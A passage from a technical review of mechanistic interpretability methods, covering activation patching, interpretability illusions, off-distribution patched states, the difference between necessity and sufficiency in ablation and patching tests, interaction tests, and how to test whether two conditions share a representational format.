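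That warning applies only weakly here, because GPT-2's average margin on the task is about 3.3 logits. Cutting such a margin by 46.7% would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which still favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so a single component can matter without changing many answers. Still, a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected this MLP direction.

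The criticism is stronger for a second set of experiments, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to fit the rule "return the donor's answer" and would probably not generalise. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger is an author of both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply. Overfitting cannot explain the indirect-object result, which held on new names and an unseen template.

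### The same network in other coordinates

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "faithful" and "illusory" are arbitrary in the three-unit network. Rotate the hidden layer to these axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The input weights along the new axes are about (0.71, −1.22, 0), and the output weights are about (1.41, 0, 1.73). The output is still x, but now d₁, the disputed direction, carries x to the output, while d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. The old unit 3 is −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃, a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, so it has exchanged roles with d₁.

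Wu and colleagues see this as one network implementing several algorithms. For example, x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and patching the appropriate term can reveal either. Makelov and colleagues agree that the GPT-2 MLP could contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, because the patching effect persists with random weights and because the same near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in every MLP along the path. They also point out that a rotation that made the MLP direction faithful would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, Makelov and colleagues treat the boundaries between components as meaningful.

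The two groups agree about much of GPT-2. In their own experiment, Wu and colleagues changed about 70% of answers with a residual-stream direction and about 4% with an MLP direction, and they too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any position information. The groups disagree about what a successful patch explains. Wu and colleagues want to know which algorithm predicts the network's behaviour under a given set of interventions, so they would count a well-supported effect through a dormant direction as a discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the network computes its answer in ordinary runs.

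Deciding whether belief and reality share a format requires knowing what later layers read in ordinary runs. A patch that creates a new route to the answer cannot show this, so Makelov and colleagues' objection applies to the claim of a shared format. But Wu and colleagues are right that a direction's overlap with the null space is not enough to show that it is illusory.

### States outside the usual distribution

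Real inputs to the three-unit network always produce states of the form (t, 0, t). Patching unit 3 gives (x, 0, x′), which no real input produces unless x and x′ are equal. This state is 0.71|x′ − x| from the nearest natural state, farther than the state produced by the disputed patch, which is 0.61|x′ − x| away. An unnatural state therefore does not by itself show that a patch used the wrong pathway.

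Grant and colleagues prove that patching states out of their natural distribution is a general problem. Suppose a class of states fills a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a state at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The only convex shape that contains the result of every such coordinate swap is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured how far language model states departed from the natural distribution after mean-difference patching, sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and a variant of DAS. All three methods produced departures larger than the difference between two sets of natural states.

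Grant and colleagues consider such a departure harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later computation. This is the case when the change lies in a null space, or when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the patch doesn't change that sign. The departure is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the patch. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, because a change that does not affect the output of a whole block of layers may still invalidate a claim about one layer inside the block.

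In one example, a network has three units that each output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network classifies a state as A when the sum of these outputs is positive. Natural class-A states activate unit 1 or unit 2, and natural class-B states activate none of the units. No natural state activates unit 3. Adding the difference between the class means to two class-B states makes the network classify both as A. One reaches a score of 0.25 through unit 1, as a natural class-A state does. The other reaches 0.5 through unit 3, so the patch succeeds through a pathway that class-A inputs don't use.

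A hidden pathway can also have side effects that the test prompts do not reveal. In an extension of the example, activity in unit 3 has no visible side effect in most contexts, but it can combine with a moderate context signal to produce a third answer, class C, which neither the patch nor the signal would produce alone. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a patch in varied contexts.

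*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patch can mislead without a dormant direction. Suppose a model stores a noun's number as −1 for singular and 1 for plural. It also stores gender as −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, but later layers ignore the gender coordinate. In (gender, number) coordinates, "man" is (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1). Patching from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal (1, 1) gives (0, 1), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is", even though both nouns are singular. The new number coordinate, 1, is a normal value. The patch makes gender affect the verb's number, which never happens in the model's own computation.

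Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Similarly, a supposed belief–reality subspace could combine a leftover trace of the prompt's wording with a separate direction that steers the colour answer. Whole-state patching reveals the problem in the gender example, because copying all of (2, −1) leaves the verb singular.

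### Keeping patched states natural

Grant and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, and call this average h_CL, the counterfactual latent vector. The training loss is

L = L_DAS + ε[½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h′, h_CL)]

where h′ is the patched state and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-unit network, the target would be (x′, 0, x′). Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly, while the disputed direction and unit 3 both miss it.

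In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the distance between patched and natural states while preserving interchange accuracy. Grant and colleagues also trained alignments on synthetic data with a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces under test. Replacing the usual DAS loss with this penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting alignments transferred better to classes not used in training. The method needs natural states with the right combination of values, which may be rare, and the subspace-only version has succeeded only on simple synthetic tasks. Moving a patched state closer to natural ones also does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

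*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces without training on the patch's effect. It looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that combining their values from different runs is less likely to create an unusual state. In the three-unit network, units 1 and 3 always hold the same value, so this criterion would reject unit 3 as well as the disputed direction.

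### Practical checks

No single check establishes that a patch used the network's ordinary pathway. Each excludes a particular alternative.

| Check | A good result rules out | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole state or component | An effect that appears only when the patch separates a direction from the rest of the site | A disputed direction with the same effect as the whole, as in the three-unit network |
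| Remove the part that later weights cannot read | Reliance on variation in the null space | Misleading combinations of directions that later weights can read |
| Trace which components write to and read from the direction | A direction that ordinary runs do not use to carry the variable | Other routes that carry the same variable |
| Test on new contents and templates | Fit to particular training pairs | A hidden pathway that works on new texts too |
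| Disturb a control position by a similar amount | General damage from an unusual state | A hidden pathway at the tested position |
| Hold later neurons within their natural ranges | Dependence on unusually active neurons | Unusual combinations of normal values |

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patching at one token position in Gemma 3 with patching at a neighbouring control position. At both positions, the patched state had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the unpatched state. Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the control recovered −1.4%, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the first result. But a cosine of 0.999 does not rule out a hidden pathway, because a small change can have a large effect.

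*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from the natural states can identify patches that use the wrong pathway. In four language models, Liu and Chen planted pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate after a patch. Switching a pathway off showed which successful patches had depended on it. On a pronoun task, two distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these patches, below the chance level of 0.5. As in the three-unit network, the misleading patches tended to be closer to the natural states than the others were.

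It worked better to limit each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer. Liu and Chen measured how much of the logit difference disappeared under this restriction. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway produced visibly unusual neuron activity. When every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural, the score was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

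Training made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with visible pathways present, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but the penalty did not remove false successes when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the genuine direction.

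In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons activating outside their usual range. This suggests that hidden pathways detectable from such activity are rare in these models, at least for patches in the residual stream. All of these patches were made there, so they provide little evidence about patches inside an MLP, where Makelov and colleagues found their example. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main directions at the final token, including the one it had originally learned. About 30% of its remaining successes on verb agreement then depended on unusual neuron activity, making them the study's first candidates for a hidden pathway in an unmodified model.

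## Why the two tests can disagree

An ablation and a patch can give opposite results for the same subspace even when both are done flawlessly. The patch may reverse the model's answer although the ablation leaves it unchanged, or the ablation may destroy an answer that the patch cannot produce. These results are compatible because necessity and sufficiency, which are two sides of one relation in logic, are separate quantities in experiments on a network and often describe different runs.

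### From logical conditions to causes

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q is true whenever P is, and Q is then necessary for P. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, without exceptions or background assumptions. No subspace is necessary and sufficient for an answer in this strict sense. Writing "blue" into a state makes a model output "blue" only if later layers use that state and the answer to the prompt should be a colour. The model might also have obtained "blue" from another token.

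Such cases fit what Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, called an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. His example is a house fire that investigators attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient, and other sets could also have caused a fire.

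Let A be the candidate cause, R the remaining conditions it needs, and O any other set of conditions that would be enough. The effect E occurs exactly when

(A and R) or O

is true, and neither A nor R is enough alone. Now let A mean that the subspace holds the donor's value, and let E mean that the model gives the donor's answer. In the donor run, A and E are both true, and removing A removes E only if O is false. In the receiver run, A and E are both false, so O must be false too, and adding A produces E only if R is true. Ablation in the donor run therefore tests whether other routes to the answer are absent there. Patching into the receiver tests whether the conditions that the subspace needs are present there.

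Mackie also pointed out that a question about causes is incomplete until one specifies the set of cases to compare, which he called the causal field. For example, "What causes influenza?" can mean what distinguishes people who catch it from everyone else, or from other people exposed to the virus. In a patching experiment, the choice of texts determines the causal field. If every text includes a request for a colour, patching between them cannot show that the answer depends on that request.

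### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), counterfactual theories have largely displaced regularity theories since David Lewis's criticism of them in 1973. A counterfactual theory asks what would have happened if the cause had been different. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), used this idea to define how likely a cause is to be necessary, sufficient or both. Write E₁ for the outcome if A is made present and E₀ for the outcome if A is made absent, with 1 for an effect that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Then

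PN = P(E₀ = 0 | A = 1, E = 1)

PS = P(E₁ = 1 | A = 0, E = 0)

PNS = P(E₁ = 1, E₀ = 0)

PN, the probability of necessity, covers cases in which the cause and the effect both occurred, and is the share that would have lost the effect without the cause. PS, the probability of sufficiency, covers cases in which neither occurred, and is the share that would have gained the effect. PNS is the share of all cases in which the effect would follow the cause both ways. Such a case either has the cause, and so also the effect, or has neither. Adding the two groups gives the identity in *Causes of effects* (2021):

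PNS = PN · P(A = 1, E = 1) + PS · P(A = 0, E = 0)

In Mackie's terms, PN is the probability that no other route O is available when A and E have both occurred, and PS is the probability that R holds when neither has. Suppose A's presence is independent of one other element, and either one is enough for the network or it needs both.

| Network | PN and PS if the other element is present in 10% of runs | PN and PS if it is present in 90% of runs |
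|---|---|---|
| Either element is enough | 0.9 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 |
| Both elements are required | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.9 |

The network that needs only one element always passes the sufficiency test, but its PN falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the other element becomes common, even though its wiring has not changed. A necessity score therefore depends on the test texts as well as the network. The same is true of a sufficiency score when the network needs both elements.

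In medicine these probabilities are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so Tian and Pearl derived bounds for them in *Probabilities of causation* (2000). Neural networks avoid this difficulty because an experimenter can run a network on the same text with and without an edit. The experimenter must still choose the replacement value that stands for "without A".

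### A parallel dispute in biology

Biologists also call a gene or a group of neurons necessary for a process when disabling it stops the process, and sufficient when activating it starts the process. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, called this a misapplication of logic and recommended "indispensable and inducing" instead. They thought it would be even better for researchers to state the limits of what each experiment suggests.

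*The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (Nature, 2018) illustrates the complaint with *eyeless*, a fruit-fly gene that biologists often describe as necessary and sufficient for the retina. A retina also needs other genes, so *eyeless* is not logically sufficient. The Yoshiharas argued that the phrase has distorted research as well as language. Neuroscientists defined a "command neuron" as necessary and sufficient to initiate a behaviour. So few neurons meet both conditions that the concept lost credibility. Even the Mauthner cell, which is responsible for a fast escape reflex in fish, did not meet both.

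Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment, not as definitions. They expect the results to differ. A gene can be sufficient but unnecessary because another gene does the same job, or necessary but insufficient because the process requires several genes together. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient also assume that it is in its normal biological surroundings.

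This defence of the vocabulary is reasonable, but the Yoshiharas' advice about stating limits still applies. As Grace Lindsay writes in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited …*, an essay on neuroscience in The Transmitter, "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Anderson and Sternberg also acknowledge an ambiguity that applies to subspaces. If activating a population of neurons triggers a behaviour and inhibiting the population prevents it, different neurons may be responsible for the two effects. For example, one pair of neurons controls feeding in the fruit fly. Activating either neuron might be enough to start feeding, while preventing it might require inhibiting both. Similarly, a subspace of rank four could pass both tests because of different directions within it.

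Some factors are permissive and others are instructive. Removing a permissive factor stops a process, but increasing it changes nothing. For example, a car needs petrol to move, but a fuller tank does not make it go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator does. In a network, a direction with the same value in every run can be permissive. Ablating it may destroy the answer, but patching it has no effect because the receiving run already has that value.

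### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turned this difference into a short calculation. Suppose several components, or carriers, each add a contribution to the readout z:

z = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here b is everything else, and the sign of z determines the answer. Patching carrier i replaces the receiver's contribution with the donor's, while zero ablation replaces it with 0. The changes in z are

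patching: cᵢ(donor) − cᵢ(receiver)

ablation: −cᵢ(receiver)

Patching measures how much a carrier's contribution differs between the two runs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution in one run. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is zero. If a carrier contributes 5 in both runs, patching it does nothing, but ablating it lowers z by 5. If it contributes 0 in the receiver and 5 in the donor, patching it into the receiver raises z by 5, but ablating it there does nothing.

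Khemais removes directions from a component's output weights instead of from its activations. For a single component the two edits are equivalent, so the result also covers ordinary ablation. With another replacement value m, ablation changes z by m − cᵢ(receiver), which equals the patching effect only if m is the donor's contribution.

Two small cases show both kinds of disagreement. In the first, b is 0 and three carriers each contribute −1 in the receiver and 3 in the donor. In the second, b is −1.5 and two carriers each contribute 0 in the receiver and 1 in the donor. A positive z corresponds to the donor's answer.

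| Run | Three carriers | Two carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 9 | 0.5 |
| Receiver | −3 | −1.5 |
| Receiver with one carrier patched | 1 | −0.5 |
| Receiver with one carrier ablated | −2 | −1.5 |
| Donor with one carrier ablated | 6 | −0.5 |

With three redundant carriers, patching any one reverses the receiver's answer, but ablating any one reverses neither run's answer. Zero ablation of all three would bring z only to 0, where the model favours neither answer. Mean ablation of one carrier would set it to 1, the average of −1 and 3, giving z = −1, which keeps the receiver's answer.

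With two carriers, the donor's answer requires both, so ablating either one in the donor run reverses it. Patching only one into the receiver does not reverse the receiver's answer, but patching both does, because 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.

In the two-carrier case, the two experiments produce the same internal state. Patching the first carrier into the receiver gives contributions of 1 and 0, and so does ablating the second carrier in the donor. The readout is −0.5 both times, which does not give the donor's answer. This counts as a failure for the patch, which was meant to produce that answer, and as a success for the ablation, which was meant to destroy it.

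Changing b from −1.5 to −0.5 reverses the results of both tests, even though the carriers stay the same. The mixed state then has a readout of 0.5, so one carrier is sufficient and neither is necessary. Any other evidence in the prompt that favours one answer acts like a change in b, so a subspace can be necessary on one prompt and sufficient on another.

The same holds for subspaces in general if a patch covers every position of a layer. Copying the donor's subspace component into the receiver produces the state P h_donor + (I − P)h_receiver, and so does copying the rest of the receiver's state into the donor. If the model gives the donor's answer from this state, the subspace is sufficient for that answer and the rest of the donor's state is unnecessary. If necessity is tested by patching in the reverse direction, a subspace passes both tests only if the model gives the answer of the run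 that supplies the subspace component, whichever run supplies the rest.

A patch can recover more than 100% of the total effect only if the other contrasts add up to a negative number, as with the directions in Tanyel and Ayvaz's account. Khemais attributes the excess to redundancy, but the arithmetic does not support this. In the three-carrier case, z differs by 12 between the runs and a single patch recovers 4, or one third.

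### Removing the distinction between two formats

Khemais also trained small transformers on a task with two input formats. Each input lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and one more token. The marker indicates whether that token is the key to look up or a substitute for it, in which case the network must first undo a fixed permutation to recover the key. The right answer is the same in both formats, so the format is a condition and the value is the content.

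In one network, a search found that patching a single site, the output of the first layer's MLP, between formats reversed the interpretation in 85% of cases. When the weights that write to this site were ablated, the network still answered correctly on 57% of texts in the receiver's format. Khemais describes the site as far from necessary, although losing 43% of the answers is a substantial effect. In nearly all the errors, the network treated the substitute as the key itself. It could still look up values but no longer reliably converted the substitute.

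When Khemais removed one attention head from another network, it misread 93% of the texts in the plain format by undoing a permutation that nobody had applied, while accuracy in the substitute format stayed at 96.3%. When he removed the MLP in the same layer as well, accuracy in the plain format recovered to 99.7%, but the network now took the substitute literally in 97.7% of cases.

The additive model explains why one format has to fail. Let the readout z be positive when the network takes the final token literally and negative when it undoes the permutation, so the correct readouts for the two formats have opposite signs. If an ablation removes every difference between the runs, both have the same z, which is wrong for one of them. The sign of this shared value determines which format is still answered correctly. If the removed contributions average to zero across the two formats, the shared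 value is the midpoint of the original readouts. Otherwise it shifts away from the midpoint and may cross zero. In the larger ablation, the average removed contribution was 6.3 logits, which is more than the midpoint's distance from zero of 4.2 logits.

The two formats here need the same key–value pairs, and either one could fail depending on which components Khemais removed. A failure in only one format is therefore weaker evidence of separate stores than it seems.

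The additive model is only an approximation, because an MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer, so ablating a head can also change the MLP's contribution. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the additive model's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when Khemais tested all 39.

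### Detection neurons in BERT

The two tests can also disagree when nothing later in the network could compensate. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) studied how BERT's activations distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. They took the state of BERT's summary token at all twelve layers, which gives 9,216 numbers per text, and called each number a neuron. For each generator, a sparse probe selected between 53 and 92 neurons, depending on the training split. A separate linear probe classified the text using all 9,216.

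Blicharz and Grunwald then replaced the selected neurons' values in human texts with values from AI texts on the same kind of material. This changed the classification from human to AI in 1.07% to 8.15% of cases, depending on the generator, 10 to 16 times the rate for equally large random sets of neurons. Mean ablation of the same neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five generators, in each case less than the standard deviation across 15 training runs. Accuracy clearly dropped only for the generator Cohere, by 1.06 points.

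They conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the prediction but that the signal is redundant. Redundancy is well supported, since a probe restricted to a stable core of 45 to 62 neurons reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, and the full probe performed almost as well when the selected neurons carried no information. Sufficiency is less well supported, because even for Cohere the patch left over 90% of the human texts classified as before. The patching result shows that these neurons influence the probe much more than random ones do.

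The tests disagree partly because of how they are constructed. The classifier is linear, so its score is the kind of sum that Khemais analysed. Half the texts were human and half came from the generator, so the mean used for ablation lies about midway between the two classes. On average, mean ablation therefore moves a human text's score only about half as far towards "AI" as a patch from an AI text does. The tests also measure different outcomes. The flip rate counts texts that move to the other class, while the accuracy drop subtracts the texts that ablation corrects from those it causes the classifier to get wrong.

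Patching in the opposite direction avoids both differences. When Blicharz and Grunwald copied human values into AI texts, the probe reclassified 0.65% to 5.74% of them as "human", 7 to 12 times the random rate. The neurons are thus weakly necessary by one standard but, for most generators, not detectably necessary by another. Self-repair cannot explain these results, because the probe reads stored activations, so no later layer can adjust to the edit. For the same reason, the experiment does not show whether BERT itself uses these neurons.

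### Interactions that single-site tests miss

Joint requirements raise a further problem for experiments that edit one site at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined which explanations such experiments can tell apart. Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. In the unedited run, A's output is a₀. If the connection is linear, patching A makes B recompute its output as

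b = ma + c

Patching B changes b but leaves a at a₀. Every state that these experiments reach therefore lies on the line b = ma + c or on the line a = a₀. The term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both lines. An experimenter could add any multiple of it to an explanation of the readout without changing a single prediction for these experiments.

When a₀ = 0, m = 1 and c = 0, B copies A. One explanation is that the readout equals a + b, and another is that it equals a + b + 2a(b − a). Patching A to 1 also sets b to 1, and both explanations predict a readout of 2. Patching B to 3 leaves a at 0, and both predict 3. But if the experimenter sets a to 1 and b to 3 together, the first predicts 4 and the second 8.

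The number of such hidden terms grows quickly with the number of sites. A polynomial in a and b of degree at most three has ten coefficients. Along one line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. Two lines therefore give eight constraints, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the unedited state. Measurements along these lines can't detect the remaining three dimensions, which consist of the term above and its products with a and with b.

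With k sites, linear connections and degree at most d, the space of possible explanations has C(d + k, k) dimensions, where C is the binomial coefficient. Single-site patching determines 1 + kd of them. For five sites and degree three, it determines 16 of the 56 dimensions and leaves 40, or 71.4%, undetermined. This percentage is a share of the possible explanations under consideration, not a measure of how much of a real network's behaviour single-site patching misses.

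The result also depends on the connection. For an idealised normalisation step, Kadu and colleagues prove that a polynomial must have at least degree five to go undetected by every single-site test. With a simple softmax connection, no polynomial of any degree can go undetected. Real networks combine such operations, so cases that every single-site test misses may be rare.

Their measurements agree with this. They recorded 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, summarising each layer's output as one number. Single-site patching would always have given some evidence of a cubic term, because the recomputed values of b scattered around the fitted line, but that evidence would often have been weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger on states from joint patching than on states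 from single-site patching. In 180 runs, this ratio exceeded the ratios for 95% of random directions. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and it measures how visible an interaction would be if the network had one.

### The four-point test

Finding out whether two components do interact takes two further measurements. Let Y(u, v) be the readout when A's output is u and B's output is v, and write 0 for the unedited output of either. The four-point contrast is

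T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The second bracket is the ordinary effect of patching B, and the first is the effect of the same patch after A has changed. If T is zero, patching B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Single-site patching normally provides neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, 0), because B recomputes its output when A changes. To measure them, the experimenter has to hold B at the chosen value while changing A.

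With u = 1 and v = 3, T is (4 − 1) − (3 − 0) = 0 under the first explanation above and (8 + 1) − (3 − 0) = 6 under the second. For Khemais's additive carriers, T is always zero, even in the two-carrier case, where the donor's answer requires both. An answer can therefore require both carriers without any interaction between them in the logits, because a threshold on an ordinary sum is enough to create that requirement.

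Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, where A was one of the heads that signal which name to avoid and B was a name mover. In the median run, the root mean square of T over 256 combinations of edits was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. A fit to the single-site data could not have predicted such small values, since a cubic model had a median error of 7.45 logits in predicting T, compared with 0.010 for a guess of zero.

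In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, T met both size limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The registered rule required every criterion to be met, so Kadu and colleagues still treat the result as exploratory.

Once both heads' outputs are fixed, their effects on the logits nearly add up, but the heads may still interact. The experimenters fixed the name mover's output in all four runs, so they did not test the first head's main known function, which is to change what the name mover writes.

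The test also works for two subspaces of one state. In the cup example, u could change the belief–reality subspace and v could change the colour subspace. A large T would mean that the colour patch has a different effect after u is applied, so its effect in belief runs would not predict its effect in reality runs.

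## What would show that two conditions share a format

Two conditions share a format for some content if the same later computation can read the content from either condition's state. For the colour of Anna's cup, this means that a single function f satisfies

f(h(c, belief)) = f(h(c, reality)) = c

for every colour c. If f could be any function at all, the definition would be nearly empty, because a large lookup table could recognise the condition first and then decode the colour by whichever rule applies. So f has to be simple, such as a linear readout of a few fixed directions, or it has to be the part of the network that produces the answer. A tag may still distinguish the two states, provided that f ignores it.

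### What a shared format is not

Suppose a network stores four colours at the corners of a square. In reality runs, blue is (1, 0), red is (0, 1), green is (−1, 0) and yellow is (0, −1). A later layer picks the colour with the nearest corner. Belief runs can resemble reality runs in several ways without this layer being able to decode their colours.

| What the conditions share | What differs in belief runs | What is missing |
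|---|---|---|
| Information | The square is at the full stop instead of the colour word | A common location |
| Location | Red and green have swapped corners | A common geometry |
| Geometry up to a rotation | The whole square has turned by 90 degrees | A common format |
| Final output stage | Two other coordinates hold the colour, and a separate layer converts it into the same answer word | A common format before the output |

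Swapping the corners of red and green makes blue and red opposite corners instead of neighbours, so no rotation can match the two squares, and CKA between them is 0.5. A quarter turn preserves every distance, so CKA is 1, but the layer that reads reality states gets every believed colour wrong, reading blue, at (0, 1), as red. The quarter turn also doesn't require a common output stage, since the model might answer belief questions in English and reality questions in French.

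Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) faced these distinctions in *Beyond the Readout* when they asked whether a model represents a sum the same way after reading it as text and as an image. They point out that CKA gives identical and rotated codes the same score. CKA also doesn't show whether two states are similar only because both prepare the same digit.

A shared output stage is the hardest of these to exclude, because every answer has to pass through the same logits. Near the output, any two runs with the answer "blue" will look alike. Juan and colleagues address this by separating the part of a learned subspace that the output layer uses to choose between digits from the rest. They take the ten vectors that turn the final state into digit logits and subtract their average, which leaves nine independent directions. The rest of the learned subspace, at right angles to those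 nine, cannot directly favour one digit over another. If the conditions still share a code there, direct preparation of the next digit cannot be the reason, although later layers may still convert that code into an answer. The same problem arises in brain research, where *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI* accepts a classifier that generalises between number formats as evidence of a shared code only if response selection and other confounds cannot explain the result.

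### Cross-condition transfer

The most direct test is to find a subspace in one condition and use it in the other. Let U_A be a subspace found with runs from condition A only. Let E_B(U_A) be the effect of patching it in condition B, for example the share of answers that change to the donor's colour, and let R_B be the effect of a random subspace of equal rank there. Then

transfer(A → B) = (E_B(U_A) − R_B) / (E_A(U_A) − R_A)

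Transfer is the subspace's effect in the other condition divided by its effect in the condition where it was found, after subtracting the effect of random subspaces from each. Suppose a belief subspace changes 90% of answers in belief runs and 54% in reality runs, and random subspaces change 10% in both. Transfer is then (54 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 44/80, or 55%.

Juan and colleagues use a different denominator, the effect in B of a subspace trained in B. If the subspace trained on reality runs changes only 60% of answers in those runs, the same experiment gives 44/50, or 88%. The two denominators give different results because reality runs are harder to change with any patch. The second is better for a question about format because it separates a poor fit between the conditions from a readout that is hard to change, but it requires training a subspace in each condition.

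The random floor, meaning the success rate of random subspaces, can be high. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested subspaces across contexts such as beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals, and random subspaces of rank eight changed 28% to 38% of the answers. In one Qwen model, raw success rates of 0.81 to 0.85 fell to a transfer of 0.73 after they subtracted the floor. They had chosen 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, which guards against adjusting it to fit the results, but the choice of 0.7 has no theoretical basis. Juan and colleagues draw their random subspaces from the directions along which the destination's states vary most. This sets a stricter floor than drawing from the whole space, where 22 random directions out of 3,840 would contain hardly any of the signal.

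Rank also matters, because a subspace that includes the entire state works in every condition, even if their formats differ. A random subspace of the same rank also includes the entire state, so the formula correctly gives 0/0. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares a subspace from another context with random bases and with a subspace from the same context.

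What a high transfer score shows depends on which condition the donor comes from. When Juan and colleagues reuse a subspace directly, they take both donor and receiver from the destination condition. In the quarter-turn example, belief and reality use the same plane, so this test would give a transfer of 100% even though the two conditions place every colour at a different corner. Copying "blue" from a reality run into a belief run reveals the difference, because it inserts (1, 0), which means yellow in the belief run. High transfer with donors from the destination condition therefore shows that the two conditions use the same directions, but a patch across conditions is needed to show that they use the same values along those directions.

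Transfer needs to be tested in both directions because one format may be part of another. Suppose the reality answer depends on one coordinate, while the belief answer depends on the average of that coordinate and a second one that also holds the colour. A subspace found in belief runs covers both coordinates and transfers fully to reality, but one found in reality runs covers only the first coordinate and has half as much effect on belief as on reality. An experimenter who tested only the transfer from belief to reality would wrongly conclude that the formats were the same. Juan and colleagues observed an asymmetry, with image subspaces working better on text than text subspaces did on images.

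### Overlap between subspaces

Principal angles measure how far two subspaces point the same way. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. If the columns of U_A and U_B are perpendicular directions of length one, the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of these angles. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, summarise them as

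overlap = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / k

which is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about k/d for two random ones.

Overlap doesn't measure how the network uses each direction. Two subspaces of rank eight can have an overlap of 0.875 but zero transfer if they share seven directions that no later layer uses and differ in the one that later layers do use.

Two subspaces can also overlap little and still transfer well. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on beliefs that the text states and another on beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. Three of the eight cosines between them were 0.53 to 0.59 and the rest were below 0.1, which puts the overlap between 0.10 and 0.14. Yet in base models, each subspace kept at least about three quarters of its effect when applied to the other kind of belief. This may be partly because the score counts changed answers,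 so a subspace can score nearly as well as the one trained on that kind of belief while moving the logits much less.

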